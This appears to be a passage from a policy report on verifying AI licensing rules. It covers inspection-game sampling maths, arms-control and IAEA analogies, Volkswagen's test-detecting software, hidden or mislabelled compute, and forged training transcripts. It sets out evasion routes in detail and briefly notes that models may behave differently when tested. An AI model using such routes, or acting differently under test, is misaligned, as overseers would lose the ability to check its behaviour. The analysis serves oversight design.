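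A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose an inspection costs c, recognising a breach prevents harm worth H, and companies break the rules a fraction q of the time. Inspecting is worthwhile only if q × d × H is greater than c, so the two sides settle at

q = c / (d × H).

The penalty F does not appear in this formula. If the legislature doubles the penalty, the inspector visits less often and the rate of breaches stays the same. For heavier penalties to reduce breaches, a licensing law would have to set a minimum inspection rate and pay for it, even after years in which inspectors had found nothing.

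### How many records to check

An inspector who gets into a data centre may face millions of records. Checking them all is usually impossible, but a random sample can be surprisingly powerful. Let f be the fraction of records that are false and r the chance that the inspector recognises a false record on seeing it. The chance of finding at least one in a sample of n records is

1 − (1 − f × r)^n.

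To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record, the inspector has to sample about 3 / (f × r) records, where f is the fraction of records that are false and r is the chance that the inspector recognises a false record when checking it. If 1% of the records are false and the inspector recognises every one, about 300 samples are enough. If the inspector recognises only one false record in ten, it takes about 3,000. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 samples work about as well for ten million records as for a hundred thousand.

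In the deterrence condition, an inspection that samples 300 records has d = 95% in the first case but only about 26% in the second. If the penalty is three times the gain, the first inspector can deter a breach by inspecting about a quarter of the time, while the second would have to inspect almost every time.

If a company with 100,000 AI chips secretly trains a model with 10^25 operations, the run takes about 7 million chip-hours, spread over a little more than three months. The company's chips provide about 230 million chip-hours in that time, so it would have to misreport 3% of them. If the inspector recognises every false entry it checks, checking about 100 randomly chosen chip-hours gives a 95% chance of finding one.

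The company could spread the run over a year, which would lower the false share to 0.8% and raise the sample needed to about 375. But a monitor that took 100 samples every quarter would have 400 by the end of the year, so slowing down doesn't make the run much safer for the company, though the monitor may discover the run later. But if the company needs to falsify only one record in a million, the monitor would have to check almost all of them. Licence conditions should therefore be written so that a serious breach leaves many traces.

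The calculation also assumes that each false record gives the inspector an independent chance of detection, which is a weak assumption against a skilled opponent. Suppose a company uses the same disguise for all its false records, and there is a 10% chance that the monitor's method can detect it. More samples can't raise the chance of detection above 10%, because a disguise that works on one record works on all of them. Against such a company, a second method of checking would help much more than a larger sample.

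A monitor watching several companies must also decide how to divide its staff. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers an inspector with a limited budget and two parties to watch. The inspector should spread its effort across both if each extra hour adds less than the one before, and concentrate on one, chosen at random, if each extra hour adds more.

Checking records usually has diminishing returns, because the first hundred samples add more than the next hundred. Understanding how a company trains its models may have increasing returns, since a team can spend weeks learning the systems before it notices anything odd. Suppose a team covers two companies, and has a 20% chance of finding a breach with half its inspectors and a 60% chance with all of them. Splitting the team gives a 20% chance of detection at each company, while sending everyone to one company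 chosen by coin toss raises that to 30%.

### Inspections between the superpowers

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They were roughly equal in weapons science, and neither could order the other to do anything. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, but they could also use these visits for spying. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington asked for seven, according to an article in the defence-policy publication War on the Rocks.

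Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Three visits would give each tremor a 3% chance of inspection (p = 3%). Even if inspectors always recognised a test, the penalty would have to be about 32 times the gain from a secret test to deter one. Seven visits would lower that to about 13 times. In practice, inspectors would have visited the most suspicious tremors, so the required penalties would have been lower. But neither government got its number of visits from technical experts. War on the Rocks calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The negotiators failed to agree on a number, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

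Later treaties allowed far more inspection. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, falling to 10 in the final years, and could keep inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, though visits stopped in 2020. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile after they arrived, and the hosts had to show how many warheads it carried. The hosts could keep the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

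Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but a breach large enough to matter would involve many missiles. If one side had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, checking ten at random would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking thirty over three years would have had a 96% chance. Under the treaties, inspectors counted large objects at declared places, so d was high even though the hosts understood their missiles at least as well as the inspectors did.

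The end of the 1987 treaty fits von Stengel's result about inspections running out, though one case proves little. The treaty's inspections stopped in 2001, as it provided. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. Inspectors might not have found the missile even if inspections had continued, since they could visit only listed sites.

War on the Rocks places AI computing somewhere between fixed missiles, which are easy to identify, and biotechnology, where the same tank can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A data centre is large and needs a lot of power, and counting the chips in a declared one resembles counting missiles at a base. But the same chips can run permitted and forbidden work. To distinguish the two, an inspector has to see more, which worsens the conflict between assurance and secrecy.

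The incentives differ too. Some arms treaties worked partly because each superpower accepted that the other could destroy it, so a small lead was worth little. War on the Rocks points out that a lead in AI might last, in which case the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring. In the deterrence condition, g would then be very large. A state that licenses its own companies has one big advantage over the negotiators of 1963, because it can order companies to admit inspectors without their consent. But each superpower had its own satellites, spies and weapons laboratories to help interpret what inspectors saw, and today's AI testing institutes have nothing comparable.

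### Keeping account of plutonium

A monitor can turn a vague aim into numbers, as the IAEA does. Its agreements call for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The agency defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly the amount needed to make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

What counts as "timely" depends on how quickly someone could turn nuclear material into weapon parts. Avenhaus and Krieger give times from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay the critical time. An inspector fails if they find a breach after the critical time, even if the evidence is perfect.

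To find missing material, inspectors use a method much like bookkeeping. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, define the amount unaccounted for as

opening stock + net deliveries − closing stock.

If nobody has removed anything and all measurements are exact, the balance is zero. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors need a threshold for raising the alarm. Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) in the balance is 2.5 kilograms, and the inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. They should raise the alarm if more than about 4.1 kilograms appear to be missing, which gives them a 94% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms.

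The method works much less well at a big plant. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and balances its books once a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity. The chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms is about 6%, barely more than the chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing. The IAEA can't rely on the books alone, so its inspectors also watch the material directly.

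Accounts of computing power have a similar problem. A company with 100,000 chips has about 876 million chip-hours a year. An error of 1% is nearly 9 million chip-hours, more than the 7 million needed for a run of 10^25 operations. With a typical error of that size and the same 5% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would have only about a 20% chance of noticing such a run from the yearly total. Computers can record their own use much more precisely than a factory can weigh plutonium in its pipes, so the error could be far smaller, but the monitor would have to be sure the records were genuine.

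Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more breaches, but it would also produce more false accusations. Both sides want to avoid those, as *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out. Avenhaus and Zamir's model shows that false alarms also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the reward for obeying. If a is the chance of a false alarm and h is what it costs an honest company, the required detection probability rises to

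(g + a × h) / (g + F).

If the penalty is three times the gain from a breach and a false accusation costs the company as much as it would gain from a breach, a 5% false-alarm rate raises the detection rate needed for deterrence only from 25% to about 26%. A 50% false-alarm rate raises it to 37.5%. A monitor that lacks the skill to tell real breaches from innocent oddities therefore can't solve the problem just by becoming more suspicious.

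An AI monitor could borrow the IAEA's approach by choosing an amount of computing that matters and a time within which it must detect misuse. The amount would be harder to keep up to date than the IAEA's, because the computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb has stayed about the same for decades. The detection time may also need to be very short. A secret training run may take months, but a thief can copy a finished model in minutes, which is impossible with plutonium.

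The IAEA's best-known failures concerned activities that states had not declared. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the history of these models into three phases, the last marked by new treaties and by what many saw as failures in Iraq and North Korea. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material while the government ran a secret weapons programme at other sites, where p in the deterrence condition was zero.

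### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In its emissions fraud, Volkswagen deceived a monitor that inspected often but was less skilled than the company. Each model needed a certificate before it could be sold in the United States, and officials based their decision on a laboratory test that ran the car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still, and then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

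About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and Volkswagen sold such cars in the United States for more than six years. The laboratory test had a d close to zero. Testing ten times as many cars would not have helped, because they all had the same software. Choosing the cars or dates at random would not have helped either, because the software responded to the form of the test, so the monitor had to vary the test itself to detect the cheating.

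In a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in the back of several diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014, they reported that one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times. They had a small budget, knew far less about the engines than Volkswagen did, and were not looking for fraud.

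Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled some cars, but regulators repeated the measurements and the problem remained. The company admitted to the software in September 2015, after officials threatened to withhold certificates for its 2016 diesel models. This is evidence for licensing, because officials could refuse approval without understanding the software, and Volkswagen then had to explain its results or stop selling the cars.

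The comparison with AI is closest where a model can recognise that someone is testing it. As with the cars, a monitor could learn more by sampling records of ordinary use than by repeating a familiar test. But danger is much harder to measure than exhaust. A portable instrument shows whether a car exceeds the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and no instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI model. The university's engineers could also rent or borrow a car, whereas an outsider can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees or the outsider has a legal right to.

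The cases also differ in who does the cheating. Volkswagen's engineers chose to write the software, and a large enough penalty with a real chance of detection might have stopped them. A model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending or knowing about it. A penalty gives the company a reason to look harder for such behaviour, but it can't deter a breach the company doesn't know it is committing.

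## Could a developer hide a training run?

A training run at the highest of today's legal thresholds, 10^26 operations, would be difficult to hide because of its size. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost almost $900 million. With their servers and cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, as much electricity as about 30,000 American homes use.

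A developer could train on chips that the monitor doesn't know about, or it could train on declared chips and lie about how it is using them. A company that already has hundreds of thousands of declared chips would probably find lying easier, because it would need no secret building, power supply or deliveries. Both methods get easier as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

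### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose training becomes three times as efficient every year, the slow end of the range Barnett cites. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 10^26 / 3^t operations after t years. The table assumes that training lasts 100 days and that chips get no faster.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
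| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 40 | 0.06 megawatts |

If the threshold stayed at 10^26, a developer could soon train a model of the same capability without a licence and would not need to hide the run. To keep that capability under licence, the legislature would have to divide the threshold by three every year. After two years the law would apply to companies with about 3,000 chips, and after six years to anyone who could spend $1.2 million on 40 of them. The number of companies the monitor has to watch might grow from a handful to thousands.

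Some supporters of thresholds want to raise them instead. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article, proposes testing every model above a certain size for dangerous capabilities, and raising the threshold if the tests find none. This would spare smaller companies the cost of regulation. A threshold that selects the newest models for testing should rise as models grow, but one that restricts a capability officials already consider dangerous has to fall. The case for raising the threshold has weakened since Anthropic built Mythos, which 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes as the first model to raise serious national security concerns.

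### Chips the monitor doesn't know about

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how rival states could check each other's use of AI chips. To detect undeclared computing, they say, a monitor must account for everything that known data centres do and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Their working paper covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. On the figures in the table, a run that needs this many chips today would need only a few hundred within four years, too few for the methods they describe to detect.

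A search for hidden chips can start at the factory. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists two properties of compute that also help a monitor: it can be measured, and only a small number of companies have it in large amounts. With the factories' sales records, a monitor could draw up a balance much like the IAEA's for plutonium:

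missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips found at declared sites.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because each can have a serial number and inspectors can count them exactly. But small gaps in the records matter. Suppose factories have sold five million advanced chips and the monitor can't trace 1% of them. Those 50,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. The worst gaps are likely to be among chips sold before anyone kept a register, because some of them have since changed hands.

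A data centre is also physically hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip turns into heat, and the building needs fans, cooling towers or chilled water to remove it. Satellites can photograph this equipment and any new power lines, and infrared cameras can pick up the heat. The electricity company's records may show a customer whose demand hardly changes between day and night.

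However, a bitcoin mine or an ordinary data centre looks much like an AI data centre from outside. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. The images would be even less useful for the 4.5-megawatt site that the table gives after two years, because many factories use that much power.

The people who build and run a secret site may reveal it. Baker and colleagues describe learning from them through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. These methods need less preparation than new monitoring devices, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 know. Better training methods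 therefore weaken this check too, because they allow a smaller site with fewer staff. AI agents that do part of the work could reduce the number further.

The monitor's job is simpler if having a large undeclared cluster is itself illegal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors who found such a group elsewhere would not have to work out what it was running, so they would need much less skill.

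Sixteen H100s would take about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations, which leaves a wide safety margin today. But if efficiency tripled every year, after six years the same chips could reach the same capability in about eight months. The rule would also apply to universities and small firms with only three AI servers, which usually hold eight chips each.

### Smuggled, rented and scattered chips

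Export controls have already tested whether a government can keep track of AI chips, with discouraging results. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. That many chips could not perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, but they could easily perform 10^25.

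Hiding chips in the United States would be harder for a licensed American company than selling them in China is for smugglers, because Chinese officials have little reason to enforce American export law. The company would have to deceive the tax authority, its electricity supplier and its staff. Smugglers also sell to many buyers, while a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. But the estimates show that a monitor can't assume a chip is still with its first buyer.

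A developer can also train on chips it doesn't own. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers use. This differs from how much they own because some of them mainly rent from cloud companies. A monitor that inspected only a developer's own buildings could miss most of the developer's computing.

Renting computing power abroad makes a training run harder to detect, because the records belong to a company outside the monitor's jurisdiction. Chinese developers could do this despite the American export controls. A developer could also divide its rentals among several providers. If ten providers split a run of 10^26 operations equally, each would see only 10^25. War on the Rocks notes that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services.

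The monitor can also look for rented computing by checking the developer's payments. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. An accountant with access to the developer's books could look for spending on that scale without understanding how to train a model. This check would fail if somebody else paid, such as an investor or a friendly government.

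A developer could also spread a run over many small sites. In ordinary training, the chips share corrections after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit close together. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. The startup Prime Intellect did this openly in 2024, training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1,700 times fewer than 10^26.

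In 2025, Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and a program rewards the better ones. The method suits scattered chips because each site can generate attempts without much contact with the others. The project shows that training over the internet works, but its scale was much smaller than the leading companies use, and nobody was trying to keep it secret.

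If a developer divided 29,000 chips among 100 sites, each would have 290 chips and draw about 0.4 megawatts. Satellites would probably not find them. But every site would need premises, deliveries, an electricity contract and someone to repair the machines. If the monitor had a 1% chance of noticing each site in a year, independently of the others, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. After two years of efficiency gains, the developer would need only 3,200 chips, which would fit into 11 such sites, and the monitor's chance would fall to about 10%.

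### Declared chips under a false label

Compute accounting is meant to catch a developer that hides a run on its declared chips. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, and its reported uses and idle time should add up to that total. If they add up to less, the report is incomplete.

The company could still make the total add up by overstating how much chip time a permitted job needed. Suppose it reports that one job occupied all its chips for a year because they ran at only 35% of their theoretical speed. If the job could have run at 40%, it needed only seven-eighths of that time. That would leave about 110 million chip-hours, which is enough for a run of 10^26 operations, since such a run takes 70 million.

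Baker and colleagues propose to compare a developer's reports with measurements from power meters and other sensors. For this to work, the monitor has to know how efficiently a given job could run and how much power it should draw, which they list as an unsolved research problem. Working out how much computing a job needed takes far more skill than counting chips, and the developer's engineers are likely to have a better idea of the answer than the monitor's.

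Chips can't yet reliably show whether a developer has hidden a training run. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even the high-end H100 has no built-in, sealed log of its use, and whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge its counters. A monitor that uses these counters therefore has to trust the developer not to tamper with them.

Cloud companies have a similar problem when they want to know what their customers are doing. They may not see a customer's data or code, but they know how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and can measure how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. A traditional training run keeps thousands of closely linked chips steadily busy for weeks. Serving a model to the public uses many smaller groups of chips, and demand rises and falls during the day. Workload classification software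 can use these patterns to identify the type of work, but a customer who knows which patterns the software detects may be able to change them.

Reinforcement learning makes classification harder even when customers are honest. Much of the work is a model producing answers, which looks like ordinary use even though its purpose is to train the model. A monitor that knew only how a company split its compute between training and inference could therefore be misled.

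### Dean and Larsen's audit

The most detailed recent plan for checking declared chips comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow AI development. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says auditors would have to check that the computing they can see matches the company's description of it, and that the company is not hiding any other computing. He argues that almost any limit on AI development short of switching the chips off depends on both checks.

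Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn this into a procedure with four steps.

The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, it also records the person responsible, the code, the data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. When a model answers questions, the company records the model, the account that used it, and whether the answers are later used in training. It keeps the text of each exchange unless it has promised the customer not to.

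To classify its computing work, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours. AI systems and staff then decide which jobs count as "capabilities" work, meaning anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. This includes training stronger models, preparing data and running experiments on better methods. The company also estimates how much of its computing capacity sat idle, for example because chips were spares or under repair.

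Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the company would publish the results every two weeks or so, along with its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be included. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for false statements.

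**Audit.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the plan with an imaginary company that moves almost half of its compute from capabilities work to other uses:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
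| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The published sample would help expose large lies. If the company had mislabelled 10% of the computing in the "other research" category, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. Even if the share were only 1%, a year of such reports would almost certainly include one. But the company writes the descriptions, so readers would have to recognise that a project described as safety research was something else. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition of capabilities work. A company that understands the research better than its auditor would have an advantage in every borderline case.

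They conclude that the four steps of the basic version could not reliably verify a real slowdown, because it would put companies under pressure to cheat. Two classes of loophole worry them most. A company might use outside computing that its log does not cover, or classify capabilities work as something else. Either could happen without an outright lie, so they recommend that each report explicitly deny both. They also mention deception by executives and conspiracies that the company's leaders don't know about. Making the leaders answerable for the reports could help with such conspiracies, because the chief executive and the board would want to check the figures themselves.

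Dean and Larsen argue that additional audit measures could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. This is their estimate for a proposed system, and no trial has tested it.

Sampling alone could get the error that low if false labels were easy to recognise. An auditor who examined 50 randomly chosen chip-hours and found every label correct could be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the labels were false. If the auditor recognised only half of all false labels, that limit would rise to about 12%. Even a very large sample would also miss any computing left out of the log.

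To keep the error near 6%, auditors would therefore need independent evidence of the total, such as delivery records, power readings and payments to cloud companies. They would also need a way to check what the sampled jobs did, which is difficult even for a single training run. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the reported work. They expect developers could probably get round these and other hardware-based checks until much more research has been done.

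Whether an error of 6% is acceptable depends on the rule. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) discusses capping capabilities work at 15% of a company's compute. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. That would be a serious breach, but 21% is far below the 66% in the blog's example, so the cap would still slow the company considerably.

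The same error would make it impossible to enforce a ban on individual training runs. For a company with a million chips, a 6% error is 60,000 chips, enough for two simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 operations each. The audit could support a limit on the company's overall research effort, but it couldn't guarantee that the company had done no secret run above a threshold.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term means a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. They think this delay would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they would use the year to put longer-lasting rules in place. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

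Auditors would also have to decide what to do about unexplained discrepancies. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the threat of detection deters much less if a developer can blame every oddity on a technical fault. But if the monitor treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will collapse under false accusations. The post recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that continue until the monitor can attribute a discrepancy to error or malice. A developer as capable as the monitor would be better at inventing plausible technical explanations than a weaker one, so the monitor would need the right to move to the next check without first disproving the explanation.

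### Progress without a large run

A developer can make its models more capable without any run coming near a threshold. An experiment of 10^22 operations takes about 7,000 chip-hours, or 70 chips for a little over four days. A thousand such experiments use 10^25 operations in total, but each is 10,000 times smaller than a run of 10^26. If the developer finds a better training method in one of them, it can use that method in every later model.

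A licence that applied only to large runs would not cover this research. Lifland warns that this gap would lead to a "software overhang", a stock of improvements that the company has discovered but not yet used. When the authority approved a large run, the new model could be suddenly much more capable. Other developers might also steal the improvements before then. Dean and Larsen's cap would cover the experiments, provided that they ran on chips in the company's log and the auditor recognised their purpose. Experiments on undeclared chips would be very hard to find, since 70 chips fit into nine servers.

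Developers can also reduce the computing they need through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one. The new model's operation count does not include the training of the original, so a licensing threshold can miss a capable model.

Chinese developers follow American companies closely by distilling their models, using methods those companies have already shown to work, and training on similar material. They may also gain from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are about six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so a developer's compute is a poor guide to how far behind it is.

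Finally, a developer can get more from a finished model by running it for longer on each problem or running many copies at once. Neither adds to the operations counted in training. Dean and Larsen's log would record this use, but a company could present research as ordinary customer use. Lifland says auditors would have to check that a company's public models were not doing AI research that the company then used. A company might also pay to use a rival's models for its own research. The rival's records would then show the computing as customer use, and an auditor would have to compare both companies' records to notice.

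## How can a monitor check what a declared training run did?

A developer that declares a training run can still lie about it, for example by reporting half the operations it used or leaving a collection of hacking manuals off its list of training data. Repeating the whole run would expose most such lies, but it would take as much computing as the original. A government that did this for every developer would need to spend as much on computing as all of them combined, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

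A monitor can avoid most of this cost because training happens in steps, each of which changes the model's parameters a little. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training in case a machine fails. Anyone who has one checkpoint, the data the model processed next and suitable chips can repeat that stretch of training and check whether it produces the next checkpoint. This is called recomputation. The monitor can repeat a few randomly chosen stretches and skip the rest.

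### What a sample costs

Suppose a run of 10^26 operations took 70 million chip-hours and the developer saved 10,000 checkpoints at equal intervals. Each stretch between checkpoints takes about 7,000 chip-hours to repeat. The table shows how many stretches the monitor has to repeat for a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, if it recognises every false stretch it repeats.

| False stretches out of 10,000 | Stretches to repeat | Share of the original run |
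|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.3% |
| 300 | 98 | 1% |
| 100 | 294 | 3% |
| 10 | about 2,600 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

Recomputing 1% of the run would take about 700,000 chip-hours and cost $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. The computing budget that IFP proposes for the US testing centre would cover about four such checks a year. A monitor could therefore afford enough recomputation to catch a developer that has falsified a good part of its record, but not one that has falsified a single stretch.

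Saving checkpoints more often would shorten each stretch of training between them, so repeating a stretch would take less compute, but checkpoints take up a lot of space. For a model with 400 billion parameters, one checkpoint might take 5 terabytes, so 10,000 would fill 50,000 terabytes. The developer would have to keep them until the monitor had finished.

### Shavit's scheme

The monitor also has to know that the record describes what the chips really did. Otherwise a developer could train a forbidden model and hand over a perfectly honest record of a different one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to tie the record to the chips:

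1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly pauses its work and copies the piece of the model in its memory. The chip keeps a hash of this snapshot, and the developer stores the snapshot itself. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so the developer can't swap the snapshot for another one later.
2. For every run, the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model processed it, the settings and the checkpoints.
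3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. The developer produces the transcript that accounts for each hash, and the monitor recomputes parts of it to see whether this training would have led to the snapshot.

The snapshots have to come at random moments because a developer that knew the schedule could load an innocent model just beforehand.

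Inspectors would need to check only a small fraction of a company's chips to catch a large training run. Shavit estimates that 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations at a company with 100,000 chips. Even if the company spread the run over a whole year and its chips worked at full theoretical speed, the run would need about 4,000 chips, or 4% of the company's stock, so a sample of 60 would probably include one of them. Real chips are slower, so the run would occupy more of them and be easier to find. A smaller run of about 10^25 operations would take 771 inspections to catch with the same probability.

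The scheme has gaps. A snapshot from early in an illegal run looks the same as one from a run that stopped below the threshold, so Shavit's calculation covers only runs that reach twice the threshold. The monitor can compensate by setting its trigger at half the legal limit. A fragment of a model also doesn't show how large the run was, so developers would have to keep transcripts of small runs too. Finally, chips can't easily distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate simulation. Until they can, some chips would need an exemption from taking snapshots, and the monitor would learn nothing about their work.

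Shavit left the hardest part, telling a true transcript from a forged one, to later research.

### Forged proofs

Research on such forgeries began with disputes over stolen models. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way for a company to show that it had trained a model that someone else also claimed. The company would log its checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier would rerun the training between some of the checkpoints. To save compute, the verifier could focus on the intervals where the parameters changed most, since a forged log would probably contain sudden jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model.

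Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, claimed to have forged a proof with much less computation by altering data so that training on it appeared to produce the stolen model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get one version of this attack to work, and found that a verifier could defeat another by checking shorter stretches of training. They then built their own forgeries, which took even less computation and worked against every version of the check they tried.

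These forgeries exploit two weaknesses. The verifier has to accept small numerical differences, so a forger can keep each false step within the permitted error. If the verifier always examines the largest changes, the forger can also control which steps get checked. Checking random stretches of training instead fixes only the second weakness. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works.

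A licensed developer would be a more dangerous forger of training transcripts than someone who stole a model. The thief wants to avoid paying for training, so a forgery that costs more than training is useless to them. A developer with an illegal model has already trained it, knows the true transcript, and might be willing to pay for a second run to cover up the first. If the developer is as capable as the monitor, it also employs the kind of researchers who invent new ways to forge transcripts.

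However, the developer has to hand over hashes of its transcript before it knows which tests the monitor will use. Shavit suggests that monitors keep a secret collection of tests, as the IAEA does for nuclear activity. A forged transcript would also have to pass tests that somebody invents years later. The monitor can therefore benefit from other people's research, and doesn't have to be ahead of the developer on the day of the run.

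### Looking for traces of the data

Choi and colleagues tried to make forgery harder by taking some choices away from the developer. Training normally starts from random parameters and goes through the data in a random order, so a forger could pick a convenient starting point or arrange the data to produce a chosen model. Under their method, the developer calculates both the starting parameters and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character of the data changes both completely, so the developer can't adjust one without changing the other.

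They also found that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. To measure this, the monitor uses the model's loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts a text badly:

memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on the text in question.

If the model's loss averages 3.0 on unseen texts and is 2.8 on a text from the transcript, that text's score is 0.2. When the model has trained on a text, the score jumps at the next checkpoint and then slowly fades. If the score doesn't jump where the transcript implies it should, the monitor has a reason to recompute that part of the training run.

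For this test, the monitor only has to run the model on a sample of texts, which takes less compute than training. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests, run on 1% of the data, need 1.3% of the compute used in the original training. For a run of 10^26 operations, that is about 900,000 chip-hours, not counting any recomputation.

They tested the method on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. They caught transcripts that joined two different runs or had invented checkpoints in the middle. They could also tell when a developer claimed to have used data that it had skipped.

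Data that the developer adds in secret is a much bigger problem, because a monitor can't test for texts it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues mixed 5% of undeclared computer code into one stretch of training, the memorisation test on the declared data didn't detect it. The parameters had changed by a suspicious amount, which indicated where to look, and recomputing the stretch revealed the difference. But a modest addition in only a few stretches would escape both checks. A licence that banned particular training material would be hard to enforce in this way if a small amount could make a model dangerous.

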